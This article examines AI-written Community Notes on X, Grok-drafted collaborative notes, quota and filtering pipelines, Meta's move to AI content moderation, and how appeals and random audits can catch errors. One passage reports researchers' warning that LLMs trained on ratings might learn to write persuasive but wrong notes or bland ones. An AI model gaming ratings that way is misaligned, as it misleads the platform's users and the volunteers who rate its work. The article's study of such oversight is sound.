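In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that LLMs write notes while only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note comes from the people who evaluate it, whoever drafted it. X, which employed several of the authors, admitted the first AI writer that September. Anyone can run an AI writer, but it must pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes before volunteers see its work.

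AI note-writing grew fast. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, counted 31,464 AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that users could see, according to the news site Indicator.

R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes were good enough to be shown, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers can only choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including those few others will see.

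For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This time the AI notes seemed to do worse, with 13.1% shown compared with 18.0% of the human notes. However, on posts with both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes had come first, and human notes had collected more than twice as many ratings. When Li and Bakker kept only the raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would be shown was not significant.

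The advantage also varied with raters' politics. In the main comparison by political group, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Both studies found that raters complained more often that AI notes were unnecessary, and less often that they were biased or speculative. In one of R Street's examples, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but didn't notice that the post was a joke. The human stage works well here because volunteers can reject such a note, but R Street estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

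Human raters are a weaker safeguard against a note that is persuasive and wrong. Li, De and colleagues warned that LLMs trained to earn high ratings might learn to write such notes, or bland notes that offend nobody. In X's system, ratings both train the AI writer and measure its success, so they can't reveal this problem on their own. Independent accuracy checks would help. An earlier study found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes.

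### What volunteers no longer see

People still decide which notes appear, but software increasingly determines which notes they can rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest AI writer, which their team at X's parent company runs. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes took up only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

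It does this by discarding most of its material early. One model predicts which posts will get a published note. Two versions of X's LLM, Grok, research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that volunteers would probably not find helpful. Over four weeks, the largest feed of candidate posts shrank as follows.

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
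| Posts the first model kept | 116,649 |
| Posts with a draft note | 76,787 |
| Posts with a note sent to volunteers | 8,981 |
| Posts with a note shown to users | 946 |

Most of the posts the first model discarded needed no note, but it also dropped about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which a human-written note was eventually shown. Of all the posts that eventually showed such a note, 73.4% were in the feed and 55.8% remained after the model's selection. Another model monitors the early ratings and can delete a note after only three, before most volunteers have had a chance to see it.

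X's quotas push AI writers further towards safe choices. Each writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes shown minus the number rejected as unhelpful, divided by all its notes with enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. This protects volunteers from large numbers of poor notes, but an AI writer that takes on divisive posts will soon be allowed to write less.

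Human writers can fill the gaps, because they can still write about any post. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a published note had no proposed note from an AI, and 42% had none from a person. Miller and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but it is just as possible that nobody would have written about those posts anyway. R Street found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable until March 2026, which suggests that, at least until then, AI writers had mostly added notes instead of displacing people.

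Since February 2026, X has also offered a closer form of cooperation called Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision made them more helpful on average, but only 1.8% of versions reached the status needed for display, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone. Counting every version separately lowers the 1.8% figure, but even if each successful version had been on a different post, only about 3% of posts would have gained a note this way. A shortage of volunteers is a likely cause, since half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, while the median human note had 23.

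Here an LLM also decides which suggestions to accept. It accepted 38% of those that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. Rejecting nearly all value judgements is reasonable for a fact-checking note, which is meant to establish what is true, but it would seriously undermine a consultation, where citizens' values are much of what officials need to hear.

Other platforms have copied the basic idea. TikTok introduced a similar feature called Footnotes, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and adopted its own version of Community Notes.

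### Meta's move from human moderators to AI

Notes only add context to a post, whereas moderators can remove it, and Meta is handing much of the moderators' work to AI. In March 2026 the company announced that it was "transforming our approach" with "more advanced AI systems", according to a Guardian report by Aisha Down quoted in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that, by June, Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review work for some types of content by the end of the year.

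Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that, in its latest tests, the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal. The full statement appears in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Several unnamed Meta employees, however, told the Guardian that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One pointed out that because AI works faster than people, it can make mistakes on a larger scale (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns*, 2026).

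These accounts don't show how common the errors are. Employees who deal with complaints mostly see decisions that went wrong, and some of the problems they describe, such as trying to contact a team that no longer exists, come from the layoffs and not from the AI's judgement. But Meta's figures don't contradict the accounts, because an average can improve while a smaller group fares worse. Suppose 90% of decisions concern posts in English and 10% concern posts in other languages.

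| | Human error rate | AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English (90% of decisions) | 10% | 8% |
| Other languages (10%) | 10% | 15% |
| All decisions | 10% | 8.7% |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, as Meta reports, but 50% more in the other languages. It could also make more mistakes with people who write in a dialect, reclaim a slur or discuss discrimination against themselves. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this has happened without separate figures for each group.

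The average also combines two kinds of mistake: wrongly removing a post, which silences its author, and wrongly leaving one up, which harms the people it targets. A 13% reduction could come entirely from one kind while the other increased. If the 13% refers to the error rate, the total number of mistakes will still rise once the AI makes over about 15% more decisions than people did (1 / 0.87 = 1.15).

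The figure's meaning also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake. If Meta compared the decisions of both the AI and its moderators with those of its own policy experts, the figure measures how well each applies the company's rules. That is a fair test for moderation, which needs one answer per post, but it can't show whether the people most affected would accept the rules, or whether the experts understood a post written in slang they don't use.

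Errors also become more uniform when one system replaces thousands of people. If one moderator in five knows that a phrase is a harmless joke in a particular community, human reviewers will leave up some of the posts containing it. An AI system that misreads the phrase may remove nearly all of them. But human moderation exposes workers to disturbing material all day, and much of it has been poorly paid outsourced work, so there is good reason to use AI wherever its decisions are reliable.

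### The final say and the right to appeal

The three systems differ in who decides last, and in who can reopen a decision.

| | HyEnA | Community Notes | Moderation at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Picks comments, helps to group arguments, writes the final wording | Picks posts, writes many of the notes, withdraws weak ones | Reviews a growing share of posts |
| What people decide | Which arguments the comments contain and which are the same | Which notes users see | The rules, and the cases that still reach a moderator |
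| Who can reopen a decision | The project team, by reading more comments | Any contributor, by writing or rating a note | The affected user, by appealing |

Having people at the last stage is neither necessary for correcting an LLM's work nor enough to let them review all of it. HyEnA ends with an LLM, but anyone with the data can trace its sentence back through the annotators' arguments to the original comments and correct a bad summary. In Community Notes, people do the final rating, so they can't rate a note that an AI writer has already discarded.

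HyEnA's weak point is that no annotator reads 98% of the comments. A citizen whose argument is missing from the list has no way to know whether anyone saw it. The project team can check for missing arguments by having people read a random sample of the unread comments. If none of 200 sampled comments on a policy contains a missing argument, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the unread comments on that policy contain one. The team could also publish the draft list and ask citizens what it leaves out, which would help with arguments too rare to be likely to turn up in the sample.

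On Community Notes, anyone who spots a missing correction can join and write it, but the note needs support from both sides to be shown. Published notes can also be removed. Columbia Journalism Review found users organising on Telegram to rate notes down until they disappeared. X publishes its ratings and its algorithm, which is how outside researchers discovered the second kind of disagreement that the scoring rule ignores.

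Meta relies largely on appeals to restore wrongly removed posts, but users appeal only some of the errors. Suppose the AI wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages. Users appeal 30% of the removals in the first language but only 5% in the second, perhaps because the form is badly translated or because they expect no answer. If every appeal succeeds, 300 posts return in the first language and 50 in the second. Anyone who judged the AI by successful appeals would conclude that it makes six times as many mistakes in the first language, although the real numbers are equal.

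An appeal also needs a second judge who is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. The experiments with juries showed that errors in repeated votes from the same LLM can be almost perfectly correlated, so asking it again would rarely help someone whose dialect it misreads, but a moderator who knows the dialect probably would. The staff cuts at Meta are therefore more worrying than the use of AI for first decisions. Employees told the Guardian that it has become much harder to reach someone who can fix a mistake, especially in a nuanced case.

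The company therefore needs to run a random audit alongside appeals. For each language, fluent speakers could review about 460 randomly chosen decisions, including decisions to leave a post up. That sample is large enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within two percentage points, and the audit would count mistakes that nobody appealed.
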